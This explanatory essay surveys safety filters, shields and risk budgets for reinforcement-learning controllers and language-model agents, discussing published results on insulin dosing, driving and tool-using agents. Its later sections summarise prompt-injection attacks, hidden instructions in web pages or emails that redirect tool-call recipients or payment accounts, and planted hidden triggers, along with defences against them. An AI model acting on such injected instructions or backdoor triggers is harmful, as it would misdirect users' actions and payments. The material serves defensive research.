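Suppose a delivery robot has a collision risk limit of 0.01 per action and can take either a narrow corridor or a longer route. Entering the corridor carries no immediate risk, so a filter that looks one step ahead accepts it. In 30% of cases, a cart then comes the other way. The robot can continue, stop or reverse, with collision risks of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 respectively. The filter rejects all three, because even reversing has ten times the acceptable risk.

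One remedy is to include later risks in the estimate. Even if the robot always reverses when it meets a cart, entering the corridor has a risk of 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so the filter rejects it and the robot takes the longer route. But if the robot would meet a cart only 5% of the time, the risk is 0.005, so the filter accepts the corridor and the robot will occasionally have no acceptable action.

To exclude that possibility, a designer can work backwards:

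1. Mark every state with no acceptable action.
2. Reject every action that could lead to a marked state.
3. Mark any state that has now lost its last acceptable action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

If the starting state is still unmarked at the end, the filter always leaves at least one action available. But the procedure rules out the corridor no matter how rare the carts are, and it requires knowing every state that could follow each action.

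Researchers in formal verification call filters of this kind *shields*. Shielding for reinforcement learning and *safety layers*, which correct continuous actions, both date from 2018. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that classical shields block any action that could eventually lead to a bad state, however small the probability. This gives a strong guarantee but can block nearly every action. In the four-action example, a classical shield allows only stopping.

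Later shields tolerate some risk, and several of them don't rule out reaching a state with no acceptable action. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that an acceptable action always exists. When none does in practice, it allows the action closest to the limit and others with a similar risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks whether the program could stay safe for a fixed number of further steps, but acknowledges that the program may still reach a state where it no longer can.

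Another approach is to set the limit as a multiple of the safest option's risk. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an example in which the safest policy has a 10% chance of reaching a bad state, so the shield accepts any action from which the chance can be kept to 20%. The safest action always passes, so the program never runs out of allowed actions. But the limit no longer caps risk at a fixed level, since it rises when every option is dangerous. When one option has no risk, the limit falls to zero and blocks every action that carries any risk.

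### Small risks add up

In the example with resampling, the injury risk is 0.9 × 0.0005 = 0.00045 per decision, less than half the limit. Over 1,000 decisions, the chance of at least one injury is 1 − (1 − 0.00045)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 36%. If every action had a risk of exactly 0.001, the chance would be 63%.

The chance of at least one injury in n decisions is at most n times the limit per decision. A designer who wants no more than a 1% chance over 1,000 decisions could therefore set the limit at 0.00001. C has 50 times that risk, so stopping would be the only action allowed. A per-action limit that allows useful work can permit an unacceptable total risk, so the designer has to check both the per-action limit and the total risk.

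Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, address accumulation and traps together. They train a backup policy only to minimise the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state. At each step, the filter estimates the probability of a violation if the program executed the proposed action and the backup policy then took over permanently. If that probability is below the limit for the step, the program executes the action. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The program therefore always has a fallback action, and the estimate already includes the risk of following the backup policy.

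The limits for all the steps must add up to no more than the total risk allowed, ε, so in an episode of T steps each limit can be ε/T. If an episode ends in a violation, either the backup policy acted throughout, or there was a last step at which the filter accepted a proposed action and only the backup policy acted afterwards. The limit at that step bounds the chance of the second case. The total chance of a violation is therefore at most the sum of the limits plus the backup policy's risk from the starting state.

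The strength of the guarantee depends on how the program gets its risk estimates. If it knows the transition probabilities, the guarantee applies from the start of training. If it estimates them from data, it gets only a statistical guarantee. If it learns a risk critic directly, without a model of the task, the estimates provably converge, but early ones may be unreliable.

Heck and colleagues prove that a filter can't enforce a limit on total risk and also avoid all unnecessary interference. In their example, chance leads to one of two states, and each state offers a harmless action and one that is certain to cause harm. The limit on total risk is 50%. A policy that takes the harmful action in only one of the two states is within the limit, so ideally the filter wouldn't interfere with it. But if the filter allows the harmful action in both states, another policy can take it in both and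 cause harm every time. The filter observes only one of the paths an episode could have taken, so it has to block an action that would have been acceptable under some policies.

In Heck and colleagues' experiments, a *pessimistic* shield, which assumes the worst about the other paths, allowed no more than a classical shield. An *optimistic* shield, which assumes the best, blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its safety guarantee is weaker. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does guarantee a bound on total risk, using an upper bound on the lowest risk achievable from each state.

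### Risk gating for insulin and navigation

In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a learned filter on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. Every three minutes, the controller chooses an insulin dose from a fixed list. It can't observe meals or the insulin still taking effect, so it relies on the last 24 minutes of glucose readings and doses.

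For each possible dose, one network predicts the risk of a violation in the near future, on a scale from 0 to 1, and five critics predict future reward. The controller combines the highest and lowest of the five predictions:

value = (1 − risk) × highest prediction + risk × lowest prediction

It then rejects every dose with a predicted risk above 0.25 and chooses the remaining dose with the highest value. If no dose remains, it chooses the one with the lowest predicted risk, however high that is. During training, the method also subtracts a penalty for predicted risk from the reward, so it combines a hard filter with two softer adjustments.

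The test covered 14 days and ten virtual patients. In the table, PID is a standard feedback controller, PPO is ordinary reinforcement learning, Safe-PPO is a version designed for safer glucose control, and the planner tracks the probabilities of the patient's hidden state.

| Patients | Controller | Time in range | Time below 70 mg/dL | Time above 180 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Risk gating | 82.0% | 4.2% | 13.8% |
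| Adults | PID | 80.4% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| Adults | PPO | 77.3% | 2.2% | 20.5% |
| Adults | Safe-PPO | 76.0% | 1.9% | 22.1% |
| Adults | Planner | 74.4% | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Adolescents | Risk gating | 71.6% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
| Adolescents | PID | 66.6% | 20.3% | 13.1% |
| Adolescents | PPO | 65.7% | 13.8% | 20.5% |
| Adolescents | Safe-PPO | 66.3% | 13.3% | 20.4% |
| Adolescents | Planner | 56.9% | 10.0% | 33.1% |

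Risk gating kept glucose in range longest in both groups and needed about a tenth of the planner's computing time. But low glucose is the more immediate danger, and adults spent nearly twice as long below 70 mg/dL with risk gating as with PPO, about 14 hours over the two weeks instead of 7. The standard deviation of time in range between patients was also 12 percentage points or more, so the 1.6-point lead over PID among adults is not strong evidence that risk gating works better.

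The predicted risk was above the limit in 47.6% of steps. If this refers to the executed doses, as the comparison with the glucose readings that followed suggests, no dose met the limit in nearly half of the steps, and the controller fell back on the least risky dose even though it exceeded the limit. The predictions fell on the correct side of the limit 98.1% of the time. However, Liu and colleagues calculated the "correct" risk with the controller's own formula and the actual next reading, which doesn't test whether the formula captures danger to the patient.

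The controller also had hand-written rules that withheld insulin when glucose was clearly too low or falling, so the results can't all be attributed to the learned filter. The filter did have an effect, since raising the risk limit could substantially increase the time glucose spent below 70 mg/dL.

In navigation, the same method reduced PPO's average cost from 109.9 to 36.9 on PointGoal1, while reward fell from 11.4 to 5.4. On PointCircle1, where a robot circles inside a bounded area, cost fell from 278.5 to 106.5 and reward from 25.2 to 10.9. Both costs are still above 25, the usual limit for these tasks. Some other methods had lower costs but also lower rewards, which were below zero on PointGoal1.

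The baselines were weak, though. TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 3.0 and an average cost of 195 here, compared with 25.7 and 47 in Tetteh and Fleming's tests on PointGoal1. All of these costs are also averages, which do not establish tail safety, as CPO's results on the same task showed. Liu and colleagues give no tail figure for risk gating.

### Two tests for agents that rely on stored facts

A language-model agent that works over many sessions stores facts, and some of them go out of date. An agent might use a 60-day-old address to send routine documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, therefore apply two tests to each action that has outside consequences. With L for the loss if the agent goes ahead, they require

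E[L] ≤ δ and P(L > δ) ≤ ε.

An action's expected loss must also be no greater than the expected loss from not acting. Before rejecting an action, the agent can check some of the stored facts if the result could change its decision and is worth the effort. If the action still doesn't meet the conditions, the agent abstains.

In the four-action example, δ = 1 and ε = 0.03 give the same result as the two separate risk limits. A passes the probability test, with a 1.4% chance of causing a loss above 1, but its expected loss of 4.1 is too high. B fails both tests, while C and D pass both. The probability test is needed to reject an action with a 5% chance of losing 10, because its expected loss is only 0.5. Both tests put injury and damage on one scale, so they depend on severity weights, unlike the separate limits.

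Wang and colleagues tested this on ToolSandbox, a simulated set of messaging and device tools, with 600 cases and three runs of each. An agent that carried out every proposed action executed a harmful one in 66.7% of them. An agent using the two tests and the checks executed no harmful actions and still carried out every safe action proposed. A simpler version with a fixed way of choosing checks was equally safe, but its checks used about 50% more resources. Harm still occurred in 7.0% of all episodes when the count included mistakes in planning or in understanding the user, which the tests were not meant to catch.

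The results were worse on AppWorld, another simulated environment, where Wang and colleagues used only part of the system. The number of cases with a harmful action fell from 36 to 15 out of 190, but the agent also failed to carry out about 29% of the safe actions, and the share of tasks it completed fell from 35.5% to 28.0%.

### Soft and hard versions of the same shield

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) compares a hard filter with soft reweighting. The policy adapts to a new task without further training by taking the record of its earlier episodes as input. Four critics predict how much more cost the episode will incur after each candidate action, and the shield compares the highest prediction with the budget remaining in the current episode.

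Both the hard and soft versions first set a limit by multiplying the unspent budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task. The hard version removes every candidate whose predicted cost exceeds this limit. If none is left, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost. The soft version multiplies a candidate's weight by e⁻ˣ, where x is the amount by which its predicted cost exceeds the limit, so an excess of 1 reduces the weight to 37% and an excess of 5 to less than 1%. Because the limit is higher than the unspent budget, even the hard version can accept an action whose predicted cost is somewhat over budget.

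The soft shield generally improved on the unshielded policy. In a small grid world with hidden hazards, it reduced average cost from 1.66 to 0.87 and raised return from 0.62 to 0.90. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, it reduced cost by 81% but also reduced return by 39%.

The hard and soft versions performed similarly on most of the five tasks. In the grid world, the hard version had a slightly lower cost and a slightly lower return. On HalfCheetah, it had a higher return but also a higher cost. Kwon and colleagues point out that the network's errors in predicting the next state were about five times as large on this task as on any other. With errors of that size, a hard cutoff can easily accept a bad candidate or reject a good one. They chose the soft version for their main experiments.

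These comparisons use average cost per episode, so they don't show which version is better at preventing rare disasters. Kwon and colleagues bound how far the safety margin can shrink in one step, given the prediction errors, but they don't guarantee safety over a whole run. Neither version sets a fixed risk limit. The test uses the unspent budget, so an action that fails late in a high-cost episode could have passed at the start with the same predicted cost.

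## Whether an unspent budget should loosen the limit

The shield that Kwon and colleagues tested depends on the unspent budget, so it is more permissive after a harmless start than after one that used much of the budget. A filter with fixed limits allows or blocks the same actions regardless of what happened earlier. In this comparison, "unspent budget" means the part not yet used in the current episode.

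### Arguments for each kind of limit

A designer can set a fixed limit based on how bad the harm is. The best argument for this is that earlier good behavior doesn't make a catastrophe less bad. An injury at step 900 is as severe as the same injury at step 1. A clean record is also weak evidence that the next action is safe, because a policy with an injury risk of 0.001 per step has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an injury.

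*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) starts from severity when choosing tools for language-model agents. It gives low-, medium- and high-risk tools penalties of 0, 1 and 4, so that an agent will not delete or send something irreversibly just to save a few reversible steps. Because these are penalties rather than limits, a long enough chain of medium-risk steps would still score worse than one irreversible action.

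The best argument for deriving the limit from the unspent budget instead is that a fixed limit needlessly forbids some actions. Suppose a robot may do 25 units of damage over 1,000 steps, and the only damage is scratched paint. The highest fixed limit that guarantees a total of at most 25 is 0.025 per step. A robot that has scratched nothing for 990 steps then can't brush against a wall if that would do 0.5 units of damage, even though this is only 2% of the budget. Raising the fixed limit to 0.5 would allow the contact, but it would also allow a total of 500.

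Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated what can happen when nobody limits the total. Each of 50 purchasing agents could place orders of up to $50,000, and their company tolerated a combined exposure of $250,000. A price alert gave all of them a reason to buy at once. Every order stayed within its own limit, but the combined exposure averaged 2.4 times the tolerated amount. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times that amount. When information arrived late, halting all purchases once the observed loss reached the tolerance still led to 2.2 times that amount.

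Adding a shared budget kept exposure near 0.48 times the tolerated amount for any number of agents. Before each order went through, a pessimistic estimate of its unrecoverable loss was deducted from the budget. However, the budget let only 14% of the purchases prompted by the alert go ahead. This is good evidence for limiting the total, but not for loosening the limit on a single order, because that limit stayed at $50,000.

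### Dividing the unspent budget by the steps left

Timofey Tomashevskiy's *Constraint Projection Safety Shield*, published in May 2026 in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, is a clear example of a limit derived from a budget. Before each step it calculates

limit = unspent budget / steps left.

The shield replaces any proposed action that would cost more than the limit with a safer one. With a budget of 25 and 1,000 steps, the limit starts at 0.025. If the episode incurs no cost, the limit grows as follows:

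| Steps left | Limit if nothing has been spent |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.025 |
| 500 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 25 |

On the last step, one action can use the whole budget.

The total still can't exceed 25, provided that the shield has each action's exact cost and always has a fallback action within the limit. Write R for the unspent budget, which starts at 25, and n for the number of steps left, including the current one. If R is not negative before a step, the executed action costs at most R/n, which is at most R because n is at least 1, so R is not negative after the step either. By induction, R is not negative at the end of the episode, so the total cost is at most 25.

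Tomashevskiy proves the same bound in a different way, by assuming that the limits themselves add up to no more than the budget. That condition need not hold. In an episode with no cost, the limits add up to

25 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 187.

The induction shows that the bound doesn't need the condition.

Under the same assumptions, the basic limit can stay the same or rise, but never fall. After a step that uses at most R/n, the unspent budget is at least R − R/n = R(n − 1)/n. Dividing by the n − 1 remaining steps gives at least R/n, which was the previous limit. Tomashevskiy describes a shield that tightens as an episode uses up its budget, but this formula can't tighten the limit while the shield is working as intended. Even if every step uses the full limit, the limit stays at 0.025.

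That does have the advantage that a fallback action with a cost of 0.025 or less in every state is always within the limit, because the limit never falls below 0.025.

The complete shield also multiplies the limit by a number between 0 and 1, which is lower when traffic is dense or changing quickly. This can tighten the limit to below 0.025, which may leave the shield without an acceptable fallback.

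### The driving results

Tomashevskiy tested the shield on four simulated driving tasks: merging, motorway driving, crossing an intersection and following a racetrack. Each task had four versions, from stable traffic to traffic that changed a lot. The cost measured closeness to other vehicles or to the edge of the road, because collisions were too rare to learn much from.

Adding a shield to a policy trained with DQN (deep Q-network), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, reduced the average collision rate by 91.6%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The policy was the same with and without the shield, so the reduction came from the shield. The improvement was smaller in merging with the most changeable traffic, where the rate fell from 0.0254 to 0.0198.

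The experiment doesn't show that the budget formula prevented the collisions, because it included no comparison with a fixed limit or with a shield that adjusted only for traffic. Any reasonable rule for replacing actions that bring the car too close to others might have prevented most of them. The error ranges are also hard to trust, because the standard deviations are almost the same for collision rate, closeness and distance, which are on different scales.

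Tomashevskiy objects to fixed limits because a margin suitable for light traffic can be unsafe in heavy traffic. That is a good reason to take traffic into account, but a fixed limit on collision risk can do so too if the risk estimate depends on traffic.

### Looser budget rules

The induction only requires each action to cost no more than the unspent budget, so a designer could skip dividing by the number of steps left and still keep the total at or below 25. But the first action could then use the entire budget, and the program would need a zero-cost action at each of the remaining 999 steps. The division prevents this by spreading the cost across the steps.

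Kwon and colleagues do compare the whole unspent budget with a predicted cost, but that cost covers the rest of the episode, not just the next step. Across a range of budgets, their average costs were mostly within the limit. The exceptions were mainly at budgets near zero, where even a small cost exceeds the limit.

A still looser rule appears in *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026), which trains programs to defend a computer network. Its shield blocks costly actions only after the budget has run out. With 1 unit left, an action that costs 10 would pass and take the total 9 over budget. The paper therefore measures how often episodes go over budget instead of guaranteeing that none will.

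### When harm is a matter of chance

All of these rules become less reliable when the harm an action will do is uncertain. In the four-action example, an episode has 1,000 decisions and a total budget of 5. If the filter compares each action's expected harm with the unspent budget and subtracts only the harm that occurs, action A passes because its expected harm is 4.1. A does no harm 98.6% of the time, and in those cases the budget stays at 5 and A passes again.

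The filter counts the budget as unspent whenever A happens to cause no harm, so the program can keep taking A until something goes wrong, which is almost certain to happen within 1,000 decisions. The first harm is an injury 29% of the time and property damage otherwise. If the program stops after that, the expected cost of the episode is about 293, nearly 60 times the budget.

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) proposes *budget-conditioned reachability*. The method defines V(s) as the lowest expected future cost achievable from state s, and Q(s, a) as the lowest achievable after taking action a there. An action is acceptable if Q(s, a) is at most the tracked budget b.

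If outcomes are certain, b can simply be the unspent budget. If they depend on chance, an unlucky result can lead to a state where V is higher than the unspent budget, which leaves no acceptable action. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update b differently. Without discounting, their rule is

new b = V(s′) + b − Q(s, a)

where s′ is the state that actually follows.

In the four-action example, stopping is always possible and has zero cost, so V is zero and Q is the action's expected cost. Taking A lowers b from 5 to 0.9, whether or not anything goes wrong. The program can then take C once, which lowers b to 0.2, and after that it can only stop. The expected total cost is 4.8, within the budget.

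The tracked budget can also go up. Suppose an action has no immediate cost but has a 10% chance of leading to a state where a further cost of 40 is unavoidable. Its Q is 4, so it passes with b = 5. If the bad state follows, b becomes 40 + 5 − 4 = 41. Otherwise, b becomes 1. The expected value of b is still 5.

This is the right way to keep the *expected* cost within a budget, and Brahmanage and Kumar prove that it does so. But it does not protect against the worst episodes. An unlucky episode in the last example may have a cost of 41, and in the four-action example the filter accepts A's injury risk on the first decision. An injury there would leave b at 0.9, the same value as without an injury.

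### Results for budget-conditioned reachability

Brahmanage and Kumar trained policies on recorded data, without letting them experiment. They kept every recorded example but paired each action only with tracked budgets at least as large as its Q, so that the policy would learn to take an action only when the budget covers it. The budget therefore shaped the policy during training rather than serving as a separate check on each action at run time. Average cost was within the limit on all 38 tasks in a standard simulated set. The method also supports a separate budget for each kind of harm, and an action must satisfy all of them.

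Individual results varied widely. On PointButton1, the average cost was 0.79 times the limit and the standard deviation was 2.10 times the limit, so some results must have been far over the limit.

Tracking the exact unspent budget also kept average cost within the limit on all 29 tasks that involve chance, which is better than the theory might suggest. The new rule gave slightly lower costs and slightly higher rewards on average. The failure in the four-action example can still happen, but these tasks were not extreme enough to produce it.

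The method was also tested on two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The simulated ship came within 555 metres of another vessel in 26% of test runs, compared with 30% for the human captains on the same routes. Three other methods had lower rates, between 11% and 23%, but reached their destination in at most 73% of runs, compared with 88% for this method. The improvement over the captains is small, given a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

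### A shared budget for an agent's workflow

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give a language-model agent one budget for a whole task, usually 20 units. Before each step, the system samples 200 possible outputs and scores the cost of each. It then takes a weighted average of the worst 5%, with more weight on the highest costs, and compares the result with the unspent budget:

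- If the estimate is below the unspent budget, the agent carries out the step.
- If the two are equal, the agent carries out the step and the task ends.
- If the estimate is above the unspent budget, the system rejects the step and the agent tries another. After three failed attempts, it gives a safe standard reply and stops.

The scores come partly from fixed rules and partly from a language model. Under the rules alone, a low-risk data read scores 0.4, and an irreversible action rated high risk scores 13.2. The irreversible action therefore passes at the start of a task but fails after 18 harmless reads, which use up 7.2 units of the budget. It's hard to see why those reads should make the action less acceptable. An irreversible action rated critical scores at least 26.4 and never passes, so the initial budget also acts as a fixed limit on the score of any single action.

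The main test used attacks on agents built from Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The table gives the average share of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | No defense | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions in the user's request | 76.89% | 45.15% |
| Malicious instructions in material the agent reads | 48.60% | 29.73% |
| Hidden trigger planted in advance | 85.19% | 35.19% |

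The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Replacing the estimate of the worst outcomes with a plain average removed nearly all of the benefit. Malicious instructions in the user's request then succeeded about 79% of the time, slightly more often than with no defense. This supports measuring the tail of each step's cost.

Even with the shared budget, 30% to 45% of attacks succeeded, which is far too many for an agent that can do serious damage. The system also needed 2.34 times as much computation. In a separate test with GPT-4o, it missed 3.93% of risky cases and wrongly flagged 36.68% of harmless ones.

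The evidence that *sharing* the budget helps is weaker. In that separate test, GuardAgent, which checks each step on its own, let 5.04% of attacks succeed and completed 34.93% of tasks. Pan and colleagues' system let 3.93% of attacks succeed and completed 63.32% of tasks. But the two systems also estimate risk differently, and no experiment used the same estimates with a fixed limit for each step.

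### Spending an allowance of probability

A budget can also be of probability rather than cost. In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Molly Wang (2026) considers an agent that creates helper agents, which can create more helpers. Her method, *progressive risk vesting*, lets them work freely in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can't cause the harm in question. They need approval only for an action with irreversible effects outside the sandbox, or for access that would make such an action possible.

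The whole task has a fixed allowance, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe. Each request then goes through these steps:

1. Fixed rules on permissions and destinations reject requests that are never acceptable.
2. A separate program, which the agents can't alter, sets an upper bound on the probability that the request leads to catastrophe.
3. If the bound is larger than the remaining allowance, the program refuses the request or asks for a narrower one.
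4. Otherwise it subtracts the bound from the allowance and approves the request.

Five approvals, each with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe, use up an allowance of 1%, even if all five actions turn out to be harmless. The chance of at least one catastrophe is at most the sum of the individual chances, so it can't exceed 1%. This is true even if the failures are related, for example because several helpers use the same faulty tool.

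Goodall and Belardinelli's step limits also add up to a total risk, but Wang's method sets the risk allowed for each request when it arrives, so a task can use its allowed risk on a few important actions.

The guarantee depends on the bounds being correct for the requests that reach the program. Suppose half of all requests are harmless and half have a 1% chance of catastrophe. An estimate of 0.5% for every request is right on average. But if the parent agent handles the harmless requests itself and passes on only the risky ones, the true risk of each is 1%, twice the amount counted against the budget. Checking calibration on ordinary requests would not reveal the error.

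Wang also shows why limiting each action isn't enough when agents can pass on their authority. In her mathematical model, every agent with authority has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance of a catastrophe is 1.23% if each agent authorizes 0.6 others on average, and 51.86% if each authorizes 1.4. Cutting the individual risk to 0.001% lowers the latter only to 51.10%, because the number of agents can grow without end.

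A simulation compared two rules for a risk budget: deducting risk for every helper when it is created, or only for the helper that acts. With a budget of 5% and a deduction of 1% per helper, the first rule allowed at most five helpers, while the second made it worthwhile to create 14 and choose the best. Average usefulness rose from 0.6971 under the first rule to 0.7372 under the second. The simulation assumed that the deductions were correct, so its results are not evidence about safety in real agents.

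### Combining a ceiling with a budget

The two kinds of limit address different problems, so a designer can use both. Applied to the Constraint Projection Safety Shield, the combined rule is

limit = the smaller of a fixed ceiling and (unspent budget / steps left).

The total still can't exceed the budget, because the ceiling can only lower the limit. With a ceiling of 0.1, a budget of 25 and 1,000 steps, the limit starts at 0.025. If nothing is spent, it reaches 0.1 with 250 steps left and then stays there instead of rising to 25.

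A ceiling of 0.1 per step may make some of the budget unusable, because with n steps left the program can spend at most another 0.1 × n. If it has spent nothing by the time 100 steps remain, it can use only 10 of its budget of 25. The robot in the earlier example could never brush against the wall, because that contact has a cost of 0.5. This is too strict if the only harm is scratched paint. A ceiling of 2 would be more sensible, since it would allow the contact in the last 50 steps of an episode with no earlier cost. For injuries, a designer would want a low ceiling that unspent budget cannot raise.

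When harm depends on chance, the ceiling should apply to the risk estimates, and the risk of each action should count against the budget even if no harm follows. The next table applies this to 1,000 decisions in the four-action example. The ceilings are the earlier limits of 0.001 for injury and 0.05 for property damage. The budget starts at 25, each action reduces it by the action's expected cost, and the program takes the most rewarding action that passes.

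| Rule | Actions taken | Total reward | Chance of an injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceilings only | C 1,000 times | 6,000 | 39% |
| Budget only | A 6 times, then D | 2,048 | 2.4% |
| Both | C 35 times, then D | 2,140 | 1.7% |

The ceilings alone leave a high total risk. The budget alone keeps the total low, but the policy spends the budget on the most dangerous action. Using both gives a lower risk of injury than either one alone. It also earns slightly more reward than the budget alone, because A uses up the budget quickly for little extra reward, though this won't be true of every task. But it earns nearly two thirds less than the ceilings alone. A designer who can't accept a 39% chance of injury has to accept a large loss of reward or find a safer way to do the work.

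A serious objection to the ceiling is that the combined rule never allows A, which has a 0.4% chance of injuring someone, but allows C 35 times, with a total chance of 1.7%. If taking A once were extremely valuable, refusing it while accepting the larger total risk would be hard to justify by expected harm alone.

One reply is that it matters who bears the risk. Thirty-five uses of C may expose 35 people to a risk of 0.05% each, while A exposes one person to eight times as much. That reply fails if the same person is exposed every time. A more practical answer is to let a person approve the rare action that is worth an exception, as Mohammadi and Bindschaedler do with their shared budget. The approved action gets its own recorded allocation, and the ordinary budget stays the same, so one exception doesn't make the next risky action easier to approve.

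## Setting limits from data, and the safe actions they refuse

The ceilings of 0.001 for injury and 0.05 for damage make sense only if the risk estimates are real probabilities. Many learned estimates are just scores, where a higher number should mean more danger but 0.2 may not mean a 20% chance of harm. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, built two filters for the same robot arm and wanted each to miss about 12% of dangerous actions. One needed a limit of 0.02 on its predicted failure probability and the other needed 0.24. A shared limit of 0.1 would have made the first too permissive and the second too strict.

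### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* finds the limit by checking how the estimator scores actions that are known to be unsafe. The designer chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance of accepting an unsafe action, and then follows these steps:

1. Collect n unsafe actions that played no part in training the estimator.
2. Score each one and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate k, the whole part of δ(n + 1).
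4. Set the limit to the k-th smallest score.
5. From then on, reject every action that scores at or above the limit.

Suppose n = 99 and δ = 0.05. Then δ(n + 1) = 5, so the limit is the fifth smallest score. If the lowest five scores are 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.19 and 0.22, the limit is 0.22, and four of the 99 known unsafe actions would have passed.

If a new unsafe action comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The action passes only if it scores below 0.22, which puts it in one of the lowest five places, so its chance of passing is 0.05. Ties can only make that chance smaller.

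This argument holds even if the estimator is poor. Random scores would let through only 5% of unsafe actions, but also only 5% of safe ones. Calibration sets the share of unsafe actions that get through, so a better estimator helps by rejecting fewer safe ones.

The argument requires *exchangeability*, which means the new score could just as well have come at any point in the sequence. This holds if the calibration actions and the new unsafe action are independent draws from one distribution, and the designer fixed the estimator beforehand. The argument also requires enough examples, because k must be at least 1. A δ of 0.05 requires 19 unsafe actions and a δ of 0.001 requires 999, which for injuries means 999 recorded actions that led to an injury or would have.

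### What the guarantee averages over

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the designer could have drawn. The limit from one set of 99 has a 44% chance of missing more than 5% of unsafe actions, and about a 5% chance of missing more than 9%. A larger calibration set narrows this spread.

The miss rate is also an average over different kinds of unsafe action. Suppose 4% of unsafe actions happen in an unusual situation that the estimator doesn't recognise. The filter could accept all of those and 1% of the rest, and its overall miss rate would still be 0.04 × 1 + 0.96 × 0.01, or just under 5%. Good detection of common dangers can offset a complete failure to detect a rare one, just as safe episodes can offset disastrous ones under an average cost budget.

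*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in the tool calls of language-model agents. A tool call has several fields, such as the recipient of an email and its text. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page or email may try to change one of them. Fields that determine where an action goes, such as a recipient or a payment account, made up about 12% of all fields, so a limit that allows 1% of all fields to carry an attacker's value can allow about 8% of these destination fields to carry one. In one test with an overall limit of 10%, only 2.9% of all fields passed with an attacker's value, but these included every recipient or account field under attack.

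Their remedy is to calibrate a separate limit for each type of field. They tested it on recorded runs of six older models, including GPT-4o, without rerunning the agents. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.7% to zero, but the filter also changed or blocked 30.6% of harmless fields. The share of tasks completed fell from 35.1% to 9.9% when the filter rejected the whole call, and to 25.2% when it replaced the suspicious value with a trusted one.

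Splitting the data also leaves fewer examples for each limit. Passwords and other credentials appeared in at most 22 fields of any calibration set, but a 1% limit needs at least 99. Rahman and colleagues therefore had to calibrate credentials together with other high-risk fields, which brings back some of the averaging they wanted to avoid.

### CORA and the rate of executed harm

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a related method for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A model called the Guardian scores the risk of each proposed action from 0 to 1, given the screen, the recent history and the user's goal. The phone executes the action if the score is within the limit. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, chooses whether to stop, ask the user or have the agent reconsider. Both models treat the user's original goal as fixed and any text on the screen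 as untrusted, so that a malicious pop-up can't redefine the task.

CORA controls the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. Its calibration set contains n ordinary steps, safe and harmful alike. For an allowed rate α, it picks the highest limit at which

(harmful steps that would pass + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the next step is harmful and passes.

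This rate differs from the chance of missing a harmful action. The two are related by

executed harm = share of proposals that are harmful × share of those that the filter misses.

The table compares a 5% limit on each.

| Share of proposals that are harmful | Executed harm if the filter misses 5% | Misses allowed if executed harm may be 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.15% | all |
| 10% | 0.5% | 50% |
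| 50% | 2.5% | 10% |

Suppose 30 of 999 calibration steps are harmful. Even if all 30 pass, the calculation gives 31/1,000 = 3.1%, which is below 5%. The highest allowed limit is then 1, and the filter executes every action. An average cost budget has the same weakness, since it has no effect on a policy already within it.

A limit on the miss rate has a different weakness, because it doesn't restrict how often harm happens. If a filter misses 5% of harmful actions, an agent that proposes them in half of its steps will still execute one in 2.5% of its steps. The miss rate is the more useful of the two for a filter meant to stop dangerous actions, but the designer also needs to know how often the policy proposes them.

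Setting α = 0.01 keeps the harmful actions that the agent executes on its own to 1% of all proposed actions, not 1% of executed actions as Feng and colleagues suggest. If the agent executes only half of the proposed actions, up to 2% of the executed ones could be harmful.

With α at 5%, calibration gave a limit of 0.952. On 1,075 held-out steps, the filter executed 90.0% of actions, and 2.42% of all steps were harmful and executed. With a fixed limit of 0.5, it would have executed 85.8% of actions, with a harm rate of 0.56%. The calibrated limit let through about four percentage points more actions, but more than four times as many harmful ones. Calibration picks the most permissive limit that fits the budget, so a designer who wants less harm has to set a lower α.

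Another experiment tested the Diagnostician with the same limit, and executed harm was 5.67%, above the target. The share of executed actions was also higher, at 93.3%. Some actions that the Guardian had rejected may have gone ahead after review, and the calibration doesn't cover that second decision.

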